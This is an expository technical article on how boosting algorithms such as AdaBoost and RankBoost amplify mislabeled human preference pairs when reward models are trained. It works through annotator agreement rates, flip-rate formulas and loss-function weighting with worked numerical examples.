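# Label noise amplification when boosting reward models on human preference data

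## Reward models, preference labels and boosting

Boosting trains a sequence of models, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and adds up their outputs. This helps when an error means that the earlier models missed something about the example. But when the label itself is wrong, a good model's correct prediction counts as an error, so the false label gets more weight in the next round. This growth in the influence of wrong labels is called label noise amplification. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, noted that the examples to which their AdaBoost algorithm gives the highest weight are often mislabeled or inherently ambiguous. They listed this as an advantage because it exposes bad examples, but added that a very large number of them can make the algorithm perform worse. The problem matters for reward models because they learn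 from people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and annotators often disagree on these judgments.

### What a reward model learns from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a single number, called the score. Developers build reward models because training a language model by trial and error requires far more judgments than people could give. So they collect a limited number of human comparisons, train the reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Mistakes in the scores carry over into the language model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out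 the standard recipe, in which the reward model is a transformer, the same kind of neural network as a language model. It processes the prompt and the response, and its output at the last token (the last small piece of text) is the score.

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. The label usually comes from a human annotator, but sometimes from a language model with careful instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these labels as ground truth, as one would the answers in a mathematics dataset, because annotators give them under instructions, under time pressure, and sometimes about texts that allow more than one reading.

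Reward-model datasets also contain very little repetition, since each response is typically compared with only one other, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard that had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A few careless votes barely affect an average over that many comparisons. When a preference pair has only one label, there is nothing to average, and if a model disagrees with the label, the pair alone can't show which is wrong.

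### The Bradley-Terry loss and the margin

To train on such pairs, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about the label. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which analysts also use to rank sports teams. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise preference data. Write m for the margin, the score of the labeled winner minus the score of the labeled loser. The model then puts the probability of the observed label at

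σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)).

The margin is positive when the reward model scores the response labeled as preferred higher than the other, and negative when it scores it lower. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at +2, and 2.13 at −2. This is logistic regression applied to the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss.

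Training pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a force proportional to 1 − σ(m), the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin m. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are tied and almost 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair against its label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) fairly calls the factor a form of implicit hard-example mining, but wrongly claims that the gradient is largest for pairs with similar scores. Even without boosting, a reward model therefore pushes up to twice as hard on pairs it ranks against their labels as on tied pairs, and boosting greatly strengthens this tendency.

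### AdaBoost, step by step

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, is the simplest place to see how. Its original use was sorting examples into two classes. For preference pairs one can take each component (the boosting literature says "weak learner") to be a small reward model, and count it as right on a pair if it gives the labeled winner the higher score. The steps are then:

1. Give every one of the n pairs the same weight, 1/n.
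2. Train a component on the weighted pairs. If the training procedure cannot handle weights, draw a random sample of pairs in proportion to the weights and train on that.
3. Add up the weights of the pairs that the component misranks. The sum is its weighted error, e.
4. Give the component a vote a = ½ ln((1 − e)/e). An error of 0.5, no better than a coin flip, earns a vote of 0; an error of 0.3 earns 0.42, and an error of 0.1 earns 1.10.
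5. Multiply the weight of each misranked pair by exp(a) and that of each correctly ranked pair by exp(−a). Then divide all weights by their total, so that they again sum to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as one likes. The finished model is the sum of the components' outputs, each multiplied by its vote.

Suppose the first component misranks three of ten preference pairs. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.1, so e = 0.3 and a = 0.42. The multipliers are exp(0.42) = 1.53 for the misranked pairs and exp(−0.42) = 0.65 for the rest.

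| | Three misranked pairs | Seven correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each pair before | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After the multiplication | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| After division by the total, 0.917 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| Weight of the whole group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three misranked pairs out of ten now hold half of the weight. Misranked pairs hold exactly half after the update whatever their total weight, e, was before it. Winston and Ortiz show this in *Boosting notes* by putting the formula for the vote into the formula for the update. The logarithms and exponentials cancel, so the update divides each misranked pair's weight by 2e and each correctly ranked pair's weight by 2(1 − e). The total weight of the misranked pairs therefore becomes e/(2e) = ½.

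The fewer pairs a component misranks, the more weight each of them receives. Suppose the second component ranks nine of the ten pairs as labeled and misses only one, which the first component also missed. The second component's weighted error is 1/6, its vote is 0.80, and after the update this pair holds half of the total weight. The algorithm makes the same update whether the pair is hard or mislabeled. If the pair is hard, the third component will learn what makes it hard, but if a hurried annotator clicked the wrong button, half of the third component's training signal is a mistake.

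The even split forces the next component to contribute something different, because the component just trained has a weighted error of exactly one half on the new weights, no better than a coin flip. Kivinen and Warmuth showed in *Boosting as Entropy Projection* that, among all weightings with this property, AdaBoost picks the one closest to the old weights as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In their account, staying close preserves the changes of earlier rounds and helps to resist overreacting to noise. It does moderate each step, but it doesn't limit how much several steps in a row can change one pair's weight, as the example with ten pairs shows after only two rounds.

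AdaBoost's best-known guarantee covers false labels as well as true ones, because it counts any disagreement with the recorded label as an error. Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training examples the finished model gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(e(1 − e)), where e is the weighted error of the component added in that round. If e is 0.3 in every round, each round multiplies the bound by 0.917, and after 27 rounds the bound is below one tenth. With ten preference pairs, the model must then match every recorded label, including any that are false.

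A model can reproduce a few false labels and still predict well on other examples. Freund and Schapire report early experiments in which AdaBoost ran for thousands of rounds without overfitting, and its accuracy on new data sometimes kept improving long after its training error reached zero. The damage from wrong labels therefore has to be measured in experiments, because the guarantee alone doesn't determine it.

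### RankBoost

A reward model has to score single responses, while its labels concern pairs. Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003), in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, had already worked out boosting for this situation, with search results and film recommendations in mind. Their algorithm, RankBoost, keeps a weight for every pair, while each component assigns scores to single items. After each round RankBoost multiplies the weight of a pair by

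exp(−a × (component's score for the winner − component's score for the loser))

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With components that score every item 0 or 1, the vote is half the logarithm of a ratio: the weight of the correctly ordered pairs over the weight of the misordered ones. If no component ever gives both items of a pair the same score, this is AdaBoost's vote and AdaBoost's update, and the ten-pair example carries over without change.

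Ties slightly weaken the half-weight property, because the misordered and correctly ordered pairs still end up with equal weight but no longer share all of it. Suppose the component orders five of the ten pairs correctly, misorders three and ties on two. Its vote is then 0.26, and after the update the misordered and correctly ordered pairs each hold about 40 percent of the weight, while the ties hold the remaining 20 percent.

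Two features of RankBoost are useful for preference data. The starting weights can differ, so a well-supported comparison can begin with a larger weight than a doubtful one. Freund and colleagues also note in a footnote that the feedback could contain the same pair in both orders, to represent contradictory evidence about the true ranking. No set of scores can satisfy both entries, so whichever order the model produces, one entry counts as an error and gains weight relative to the other.

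Most of the evidence on boosting with wrong labels concerns AdaBoost and classification, so it matters how closely AdaBoost is related to RankBoost. In *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, Rudin and Schapire (2009) compared the two on items divided into a good class and a bad class. They proved that AdaBoost in the limit orders as large a share of the good-bad pairs correctly as RankBoost does, provided that AdaBoost's components include one with a constant output and no good item ties with a bad one. The theorem covers only performance on the training data.

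Preference pairs do not meet the main condition, because a response that wins one comparison may lose the next and nobody has sorted all responses into good and bad. But Rudin and Schapire also note that AdaBoost and RankBoost perform the same computation and differ only in the table they start from, which records how each component does on each example for AdaBoost and on each pair for RankBoost. Results about how AdaBoost's weights behave on a given table of right and wrong answers therefore hold for pairs too, though results about accuracy on new data need separate evidence.

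### Gradient boosting

Most boosting software today uses gradient boosting, a more general procedure. For every training example, it computes the direction and size of the change in the current output that would reduce a chosen loss function. The next component learns to predict these corrections, and the algorithm adds a small multiple of it to the running sum. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the correction for a preference pair with margin m is +(1 − σ(m)) on the winner's score and −(1 − σ(m)) on the loser's. The winner's correction is close to 1 when the current model scores the labeled winner far below the loser, and both corrections are close to 0 when the margin is large and positive.

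AdaBoost and RankBoost fit this scheme with another loss, exp(−m). If one multiplies out the weight updates of all rounds so far, the weight of a pair turns out to be its starting weight times exp(−m), up to the rescaling, where m is now the margin of the whole weighted sum. The choice of loss therefore decides how much attention a pair attracts when the model rejects its label:

| Margin m | Bradley-Terry loss: 1 − σ(m) | Exponential loss: exp(−m) |
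|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 7.39 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 54.60 |

The columns are almost the same for pairs on which the model and label agree, but they differ for labels the model rejects. At a margin of −4, a pair counts about 55 times as much as a tie under the exponential loss and about twice as much under the Bradley-Terry loss. Descriptions of "boosting a reward model" should therefore specify the loss, since the Bradley-Terry loss limits the influence of a single wrong label and the exponential loss does not. Even with that limit, wrong labels as a group can still account for a growing share of the correction, because once the model has fitted most of the good labels, their corrections shrink toward zero and the rejected labels supply most of what remains.

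### Three things that go by the name of noise

Whether a rejected label deserves extra weight depends on why the model rejects it, and papers on preference data use the word "noise" for at least three different situations. A small formula from Sun and colleagues helps to keep them apart. They suppose that every response has a true value r, and that an annotator adds a personal bias b to each. The annotator then prefers response 1 to response 2 if

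r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂.

If the difference between the two biases is a fresh random draw from a logistic distribution for every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model follows exactly.

**Random slips** are the errors the formula describes best. An annotator misreads an answer, gets tired, or hits the wrong key, and the error doesn't consistently favor any kind of response. Sun and colleagues assume that slips become more frequent as the true values of the two responses get closer, until at equal values the label is a coin flip. In a worked example where the values follow a bell curve, they calculate from this assumption, rather than from measurements, that about 67 percent of labels are correct for weak annotators or very similar responses, and about 84 percent for sharper annotators or more varied responses. They also prove that, under technical conditions and with enough comparisons, an ordinary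 reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true score differences despite these errors. Slips are also the errors that boosting is most likely to magnify, because no component can find a pattern in them. The mislabeled pairs, meaning those whose labels contradict the true preference, stay misranked while the model learns everything else.

**Systematic annotator error** arises when many annotators share the same bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. The usual example is a preference for longer responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this preference among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models and explains that a longer response is more likely to contain whatever the annotator was looking for. It recommends explicitly removing the correlation with length, but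 offers no measurements. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators does not help, because the new comparisons contain the same error.

Boosting should also treat this kind of error differently, though this is an inference from the algorithm, not an experimental result. If annotators mostly favor the longer response, a component that scores responses by length has a low weighted error and receives a large vote. Pairs wrongly labeled in favor of a long, poor answer then count as correctly ranked and lose weight. Pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, quite possibly for good reason, gain weight. The early damage comes from the large vote for length, and the reweighting may correct some of it.

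**Real disagreement** is different because there is no single true value r for the label to contradict. Two careful annotators may label the same pair differently because one wants a two-line answer and the other wants the full derivation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) represents this by giving each annotator their own reward function. A reward model with one score per response has to merge these functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the result depends on who did the labeling, how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose, so it is not a neutral "human preference". The Bradley-Terry model can express a split between annotators by predicting a probability near one half, but it cannot record that two answers are equally good because every label must name a winner.

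A pair is ambiguous when careful annotators split nearly evenly on it. With only one label per pair, an even split can't be distinguished from random labeling, and the labels of a consistent minority look like mistakes. Boosting then gives those labels extra weight. If the responses contain some cue about who would prefer what, later components can learn from it, but without the annotator's identity as an input, a reward model can't apply the minority's preferences only to the minority.

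## How often annotators disagree, and how many labels are wrong

Researchers can't tell from a preference dataset alone what share of its labels are wrong, because it contains only the labels. They start by measuring how often two people comparing the same two responses choose the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree half of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2024) puts the typical rate for human annotators at 60 to 75 percent, citing three earlier studies. That range is still roughly right, but it mixes measurements of different things and doesn't translate directly into a share of wrong labels.

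### Who agreed with whom

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), hired labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other on 72 percent of the training comparisons they shared. On a subset that the researchers also labeled, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The gap is within the margin of error, but it suggests that careless labelers are not the main cause of disagreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports similar rates for a much wider range of requests. The labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

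*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports a lower agreement rate of about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. Its dataset, now known as HH-RLHF, was built from open-ended conversations. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites this work for an agreement rate of 60 to 70 percent among crowdworkers, but the 63 percent figure compares crowdworkers with researchers, and the two groups may have made errors at different rates or wanted different things.

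The 60 percent at the bottom of the range probably doesn't come from comparisons between two samples. According to *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023), it is the rate at which researchers agreed with each other in Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the studies that Coste and colleagues credit. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several samples. With more than two options, random choices agree less than half of the time, so 60 percent is a better result there than it would be on pairs. The agreement rate in *SocialArena* (2026) also needs to be read against a lower chance rate, because its three annotators each chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39 percent of samples and exactly two agreed on 53 percent, so any two annotators agreed 57 percent of the time on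 average, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Two-way agreement rates from 2025 and 2026 extend slightly beyond the old range at both ends. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, which is well inside the range. The experts agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The two rates outside the range come from small tests. Human annotators agreed close to 80 percent of the time on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), and three raters of emotional conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026) averaged 57.6 percent agreement.

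Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.7 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety when they judged the two separately. Discarding hard cases can also raise the agreement in a finished dataset. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15 percent of samples for lack of consensus.

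People sometimes disagree even with their own earlier judgments. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 cases. With so few cases, the margin of error is at least ten points, and a switch to "about the same" seems to have counted as a change. Still, some of the disagreement between people must come from judgments that the same person would not repeat.

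### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose that one response in every pair is truly better and that each annotator, independently of the others, picks the wrong one with probability h. This h is the flip rate, the share of pairs with a wrong label. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

A = (1 − h)² + h².

Solving for h gives

h = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

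Agreement of 60 percent then implies that about 28 percent of labels are wrong, and agreement of 75 percent implies about 15 percent. All the flip rates in this discussion are calculated from published agreement rates, and none of the studies measured them directly. They are lower than the disagreement rates because two annotators disagree whenever either one alone makes a mistake.

Using the disagreement rate as the error rate makes simulated annotators too noisy. Coste and colleagues wanted to imitate annotators who disagree about 25 percent of the time, so they mislabeled 25 percent of their training pairs. But two annotators who each mislabel a random quarter of the pairs disagree 37.5 percent of the time.

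For two groups with different flip rates h₁ and h₂, the agreement rate is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + h₁h₂. Bai and colleagues report 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If both groups are equally reliable, about 25 percent of each group's labels are wrong. If the researchers never err, the crowdworkers' flip rate is 37 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the formula. Agreement of 72 percent implies a flip rate h of 17 percent. A majority vote of three such labels is wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h) + h³, or about 7.5 percent, and its agreement with the researchers should rise from 72 to 78 percent. The researchers observed a close 77 percent, though they could measure it only on the part of the data with enough shared comparisons.

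The formula underestimates the flip rate when annotators share a bias. If they all favor the longer answer, for example, they agree even where they are wrong. In *TaP*, language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time. The formula would give a flip rate of about 5 percent or less, but models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

The formula also fails when there is no single correct label. Two of the raters in *AttuneBench* agreed only 49.1 percent of the time, and below 50 percent the formula has no solution. Their low agreement may be chance, or the two may have wanted different things from a conversation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that many annotations express no real preference. An annotator who must choose will produce a label even without a preference, and calling that label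 right or wrong then means little.

### Most errors fall on close pairs

So far we have assumed that h is the same for every pair, which is unrealistic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the better response has a true score d points higher than the other, an annotator prefers the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)).

| True difference d | Chance of a contrary label | Agreement of two annotators |
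|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% |

Agreement tends to be lower when the two responses seem closer in quality. Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed on the better summary about 65 percent of the time when both came from the same model, and about 80 percent when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again 73.9 percent of the time after first calling it "much better", but only 58.6 percent after calling it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's labels matched GPT-4's choices in 54 percent of cases where the average margin of ten reward models was near zero, and in 96 percent where it was highest.

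If error rates vary between pairs, the flip rate is higher than the formula gives. Suppose half of all pairs are toss-ups and annotators never err on the rest. Two annotators then agree on 75 percent of pairs, but 25 percent of all labels are contrary, compared with the formula's 15 percent. This is the extreme case as long as no pair is mislabeled more than half the time, so the flip rate lies between the formula's value and the disagreement rate. That range is 15 to 25 percent for agreement of 75 percent, and 28 to 40 percent for agreement of 60 percent. The majority-vote check suggests that Stiennon and colleagues' data lie nearer the lower end, because in the extreme case additional labels would not have raised agreement at all, since they can't settle a toss-up.

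The same reasoning applies to the limit on a reward model's measured accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels, which is correct only if every disagreement comes from a toss-up. If the experts' errors were instead spread evenly across pairs, a model that always picked the better report would match an individual expert's label 83 percent of the time.

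Researchers can leave out close pairs. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons where the crowdworker chose a preference stronger than the weakest option on the scale. However, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were still worth including in training.

### Noise ratios estimated by software

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so their agreement rates are unknown. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for probable label errors, and reported the share of samples that it flagged:

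| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab needs a classifier's predicted probability for each possible label, preferably from a classifier that wasn't trained on the sample. For each label, it computes the classifier's typical confidence on samples with that label. It then flags a sample if the classifier's confidence in a different label reaches the typical level for that different label. Pan and colleagues don't specify which classifier produced the table.

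The method assumes that when the classifier confidently contradicts a label, the label is wrong, not the classifier. It also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not on the particular example. Preference data violate this second assumption because close pairs are mislabeled more often. Pan and colleagues themselves argue that noise in preference data varies from example to example.

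The 39 and 48 percent figures are also likely to overstate the share of mislabeled pairs, because Pan and colleagues model single responses as good or bad, not pairs. Their 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are about twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe, so each comparison was probably split into a "good" winner and a "bad" loser. A poor answer that beat a worse one then looks mislabeled, even though the annotator chose correctly. The average margin of Wang and colleagues' ten reward models was negative on about 25 percent of HH-RLHF training pairs, which is closer to what the agreement rate implies.

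The low figures need as much care, because Cleanlab can't detect a bias that runs through the whole dataset. The classifier learns the bias along with everything else. UltraFeedback's 6 percent means that GPT-4's ratings are fairly predictable, which doesn't mean they are right. Pan and colleagues nevertheless use the low ratios to justify treating the first three datasets as reliable ground truth in their experiments.

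### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then examined 50 of these pairs from each dataset and assigned causes for the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

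Zhang and colleagues found that the most common cause of disagreement was length and detail, which was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was a factor in 20 and 32 percent, and prompts with several reasonable interpretations in 20 and 22 percent. Mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss, appeared in only 14 and 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

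The evidence suggests this conclusion but doesn't establish it. The researchers inferred the causes of the disagreements from the texts afterwards, so when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair of responses that differ in length, the disagreement looks like one about length. The participants who changed their minds within three days show that unstable judgments are also common, at least on some tasks.

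The result of a second test by Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain as annotators' slips on pairs of similar quality. If annotators disagreed mainly because the responses were similar in quality, a Bradley-Terry reward model should give the two responses in a divisive pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs that had strong preferences on both sides with pairs that did not. With models trained on majority labels, the divisive pair had the smaller score difference about 46 percent of the time on MultiPref and 48 percent on HelpSteer2, slightly less often than chance. Some dissenting labels therefore contradict the model by a wide margin. The Bradley-Terry loss that trained these models limits the influence of such a label to at most twice that of a label on a tied pair, but AdaBoost's exponential loss has no such limit.

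## Why weighting errors raises the share of wrong labels

If published agreement rates are a fair guide, between 15 and 40 percent of human preference labels pick the worse response. A reward model trained on these labels can still become more accurate than they are, because random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs. This is a problem for boosting, because most of what it then counts as model errors are label errors. A short calculation gives the share of counted errors that come from wrong labels and the training weight those labels receive, using assumed error rates rather than measurements on human preference data.

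### Most apparent errors can be label errors

Let h be the flip rate and c the clean accuracy of the first component, meaning the share of pairs on which it prefers the truly better response. Assume for now that the component is equally accurate on mislabeled and correctly labeled pairs. It disagrees with a false label when it is right, and with a true label when it is wrong, so its observed error is

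e = hc + (1 − h)(1 − c),

and mislabeled pairs make up hc/e of the apparent errors.

Suppose a set of 2,000 preference pairs has a flip rate of 25 percent, and a component has a clean accuracy of 85 percent. The component ranks 425 of the 500 mislabeled pairs correctly, but all 425 count as errors because the rankings disagree with the labels. It also misranks 225 of the 1,500 correctly labeled pairs. The observed error is 650 out of 2,000, or 32.5 percent, and about 65 percent of these apparent errors are on mislabeled pairs.

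Mislabeled pairs make up most of the apparent errors exactly when c is greater than 1 − h, that is, when the component is more accurate than the labels it learned from. Developers hope for such a reward model, so this is the normal case.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this. They cleaned a collection of 40 million preference pairs with reward models and language-model judges, and about 14 million pairs failed the checks. When they reversed the labels of pairs from the discarded pool and added them to the training data, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing mostly correct labels should have hurt the model, so most of these labels were probably wrong before they were reversed. The result is only suggestive for human labels, because humans had not labeled most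 of the pairs and because the judges as well as the reward models helped decide which pairs to reject.

### One round of AdaBoost

AdaBoost divides the weight of every pair that the component misranks by 2e, and the weight of every other pair by 2(1 − e). Most mislabeled pairs are in the first group, but some are in the second, because the component makes the same mistake as the annotator. The effective flip rate, the share of the total weight that mislabeled pairs hold, is therefore

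hc / (2e) + h(1 − c) / (2(1 − e))

after the update. With h = 0.25 and c = 0.85 the two terms are 0.327 and 0.028, so the effective flip rate rises from 25 to about 35 percent. At a clean accuracy of 95 percent it reaches 44 percent. At 100 percent it is exactly one half, and the weighted labels then carry no information about which response is better.

In each cell below, the first number is the share of mislabeled pairs among the apparent errors, and the second is their share of the total weight after one update.

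| Flip rate before | c = 0.75 | c = 0.85 | c = 0.95 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% / 14% | 39% / 20% | 68% / 34% | 100% / 50% |
| 15% | 35% / 20% | 50% / 27% | 77% / 39% | 100% / 50% |
| 25% | 50% / 30% | 65% / 35% | 86% / 44% | 100% / 50% |
| 35% | 62% / 38% | 75% / 42% | 91% / 47% | 100% / 50% |

The effective flip rate rises whenever the labels and the component are each right more than half the time. A more accurate first component raises it further, which leaves the second component with worse training data. Careful annotation does not prevent this, and the relative increase is largest for the cleanest labels. With a 10 percent flip rate and a component that is right 95 percent of the time, one round of reweighting more than triples the flip rate.

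Chan (2021) explains in *Notes 15*, a set of lecture notes, that the AdaBoost update is meant to make the next component contribute information the old one lacked. But if the old component already ranks every pair correctly, the only information it lacks is which labels are false.

The update has some benefit, because it also adds weight to the first component's real mistakes. With h = 0.25 and c = 0.95, correctly labeled pairs that the first component misranks go from 3.8 to 6.8 percent of the total weight, so the second component trains more on them. But falsely labeled pairs that the first component ranked correctly go from 24 to 43 percent, about six times the weight of the real mistakes.

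The closest experimental tests of this argument use classifiers. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. This resembles a single round of boosting, except that the second model replaces the first instead of being added to it. Such methods are meant to improve performance on groups of examples that the first model handles poorly. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tests two related methods after flipping labels at random. SELF retrains the last layer of a network on the errors alone, giving priority to those with the highest loss. RAD keeps all the examples and gives the errors extra weight.

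When Stromberg and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, SELF's accuracy on its worst group fell from 92.8 to 7.6 percent, while RAD's fell from 91.2 to 79.3 percent. RAD's accuracy fell to 19.5 percent when they flipped 30 percent of the labels. The difference between the two methods is consistent with the table. If 68 percent of the errors are mislabeled, a method that trains only on errors learns mostly from false labels, while AdaBoost and RAD also keep the examples that the first model got right.

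When Stromberg and colleagues corrected the labels before applying SELF, using a vote among each example's nearest neighbors, SELF stayed at 89.6 percent with 10 percent noise, so the false labels must have caused most of the fall. They also point out that making the first model more resistant to noise doesn't help, because it still disagrees with the false labels and puts them among the errors. On a set of colored handwritten digits, however, SELF's worst-group accuracy stayed between 88 and 92 percent at all noise levels. Stromberg and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the dataset, but ease can't fully explain it, since an easy dataset should leave fewer real mistakes among the errors, and so a larger share of false labels.

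### How margins turn into weights

Each AdaBoost update multiplies a weight by a modest factor, but the effects of many updates accumulate in the margin. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, explains that the most damaging false labels are those on easy pairs. The model gives such a pair a large positive margin, and reversing the label makes the margin equally large and negative.

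Freund compares AdaBoost with LogitBoost, a variant that uses logistic loss. AdaBoost gives an example with margin m a weight of exp(−m), which has no upper limit. LogitBoost's weight is bounded and is the same as the one from the Bradley-Terry loss. When the margin falls from 0 to −3, AdaBoost's weight grows by a factor of 20 and the logistic weight by a factor of 1.9. Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, notes that the weight formula is all that has to change to turn AdaBoost into a logistic version.

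The bound makes a large difference when some pairs are much easier than others. Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly, with margins of size 0.5 on half of the pairs and 3 on the other half, and a quarter of the labels in each half are wrong. Under AdaBoost's weights, mislabeled pairs account for 92 percent of the total weight, and nearly all of that is on the easy pairs, those with margins of size 3. Under logistic weights, mislabeled pairs account for 55 percent.

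AdaBoost's next component can then reduce the loss most by lowering the scores of clearly better responses. If it affected only the easy pairs, their margins would shrink but their order would stay the same. In general, a component also changes the scores of other responses, and may reverse the order of pairs whose margin was only 0.5. Freund gives the same intuition for why boosting moves away from a nearly optimal rule once labels are noisy. He adds that the logistic loss reduces the problem without removing it, and there is a formal proof of this for convex losses.

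Even with the logistic bound, mislabeled pairs can make up half of the total weight. If a model ranks every pair correctly by the same margin and a quarter of the labels are false, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10. At that margin, a false label has three times the weight of a true one, and there are a third as many false labels, so the two groups have equal total weight. The exponential loss reaches the same balance at a margin of 0.55. A single reward model stops changing at this point, but a boosting algorithm trains a new component on the weighted pairs.

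In ordinary reward-model training, the size of an update depends on both the margin m and the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is 1 − σ(m) multiplied by a term that grows with this distance. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, they found that those with more distant representations had larger gradients. Two almost identical responses therefore produce a weak update even if the model misranks them.

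Xie and colleagues consider the weak updates on near-identical responses a defect, because such responses may differ in one decisive line of code. Their correction divides each pair's loss by the distance between its responses, and it improved results by more than 5 percent on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. With noisy labels, however, the weak updates might help. If annotators make more mistakes on near-identical responses, ordinary training gives those mistakes less weight. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and responses that a network represents similarly can still differ greatly in quality.

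### What a later component can learn

Random labeling errors give later components no pattern to learn, but they do not by themselves make most labels wrong. Schapire points out that if nothing restricts the model, the exponential and logistic losses are both minimized by half the log-odds of the label, up to the scaling of the logistic loss. If three in four labels are right for every input, that value is 0.55 in the correct direction. With unlimited data and completely flexible components, AdaBoost would then get every ranking right despite a 25 percent flip rate. It struggles with random errors because its data and components are limited.

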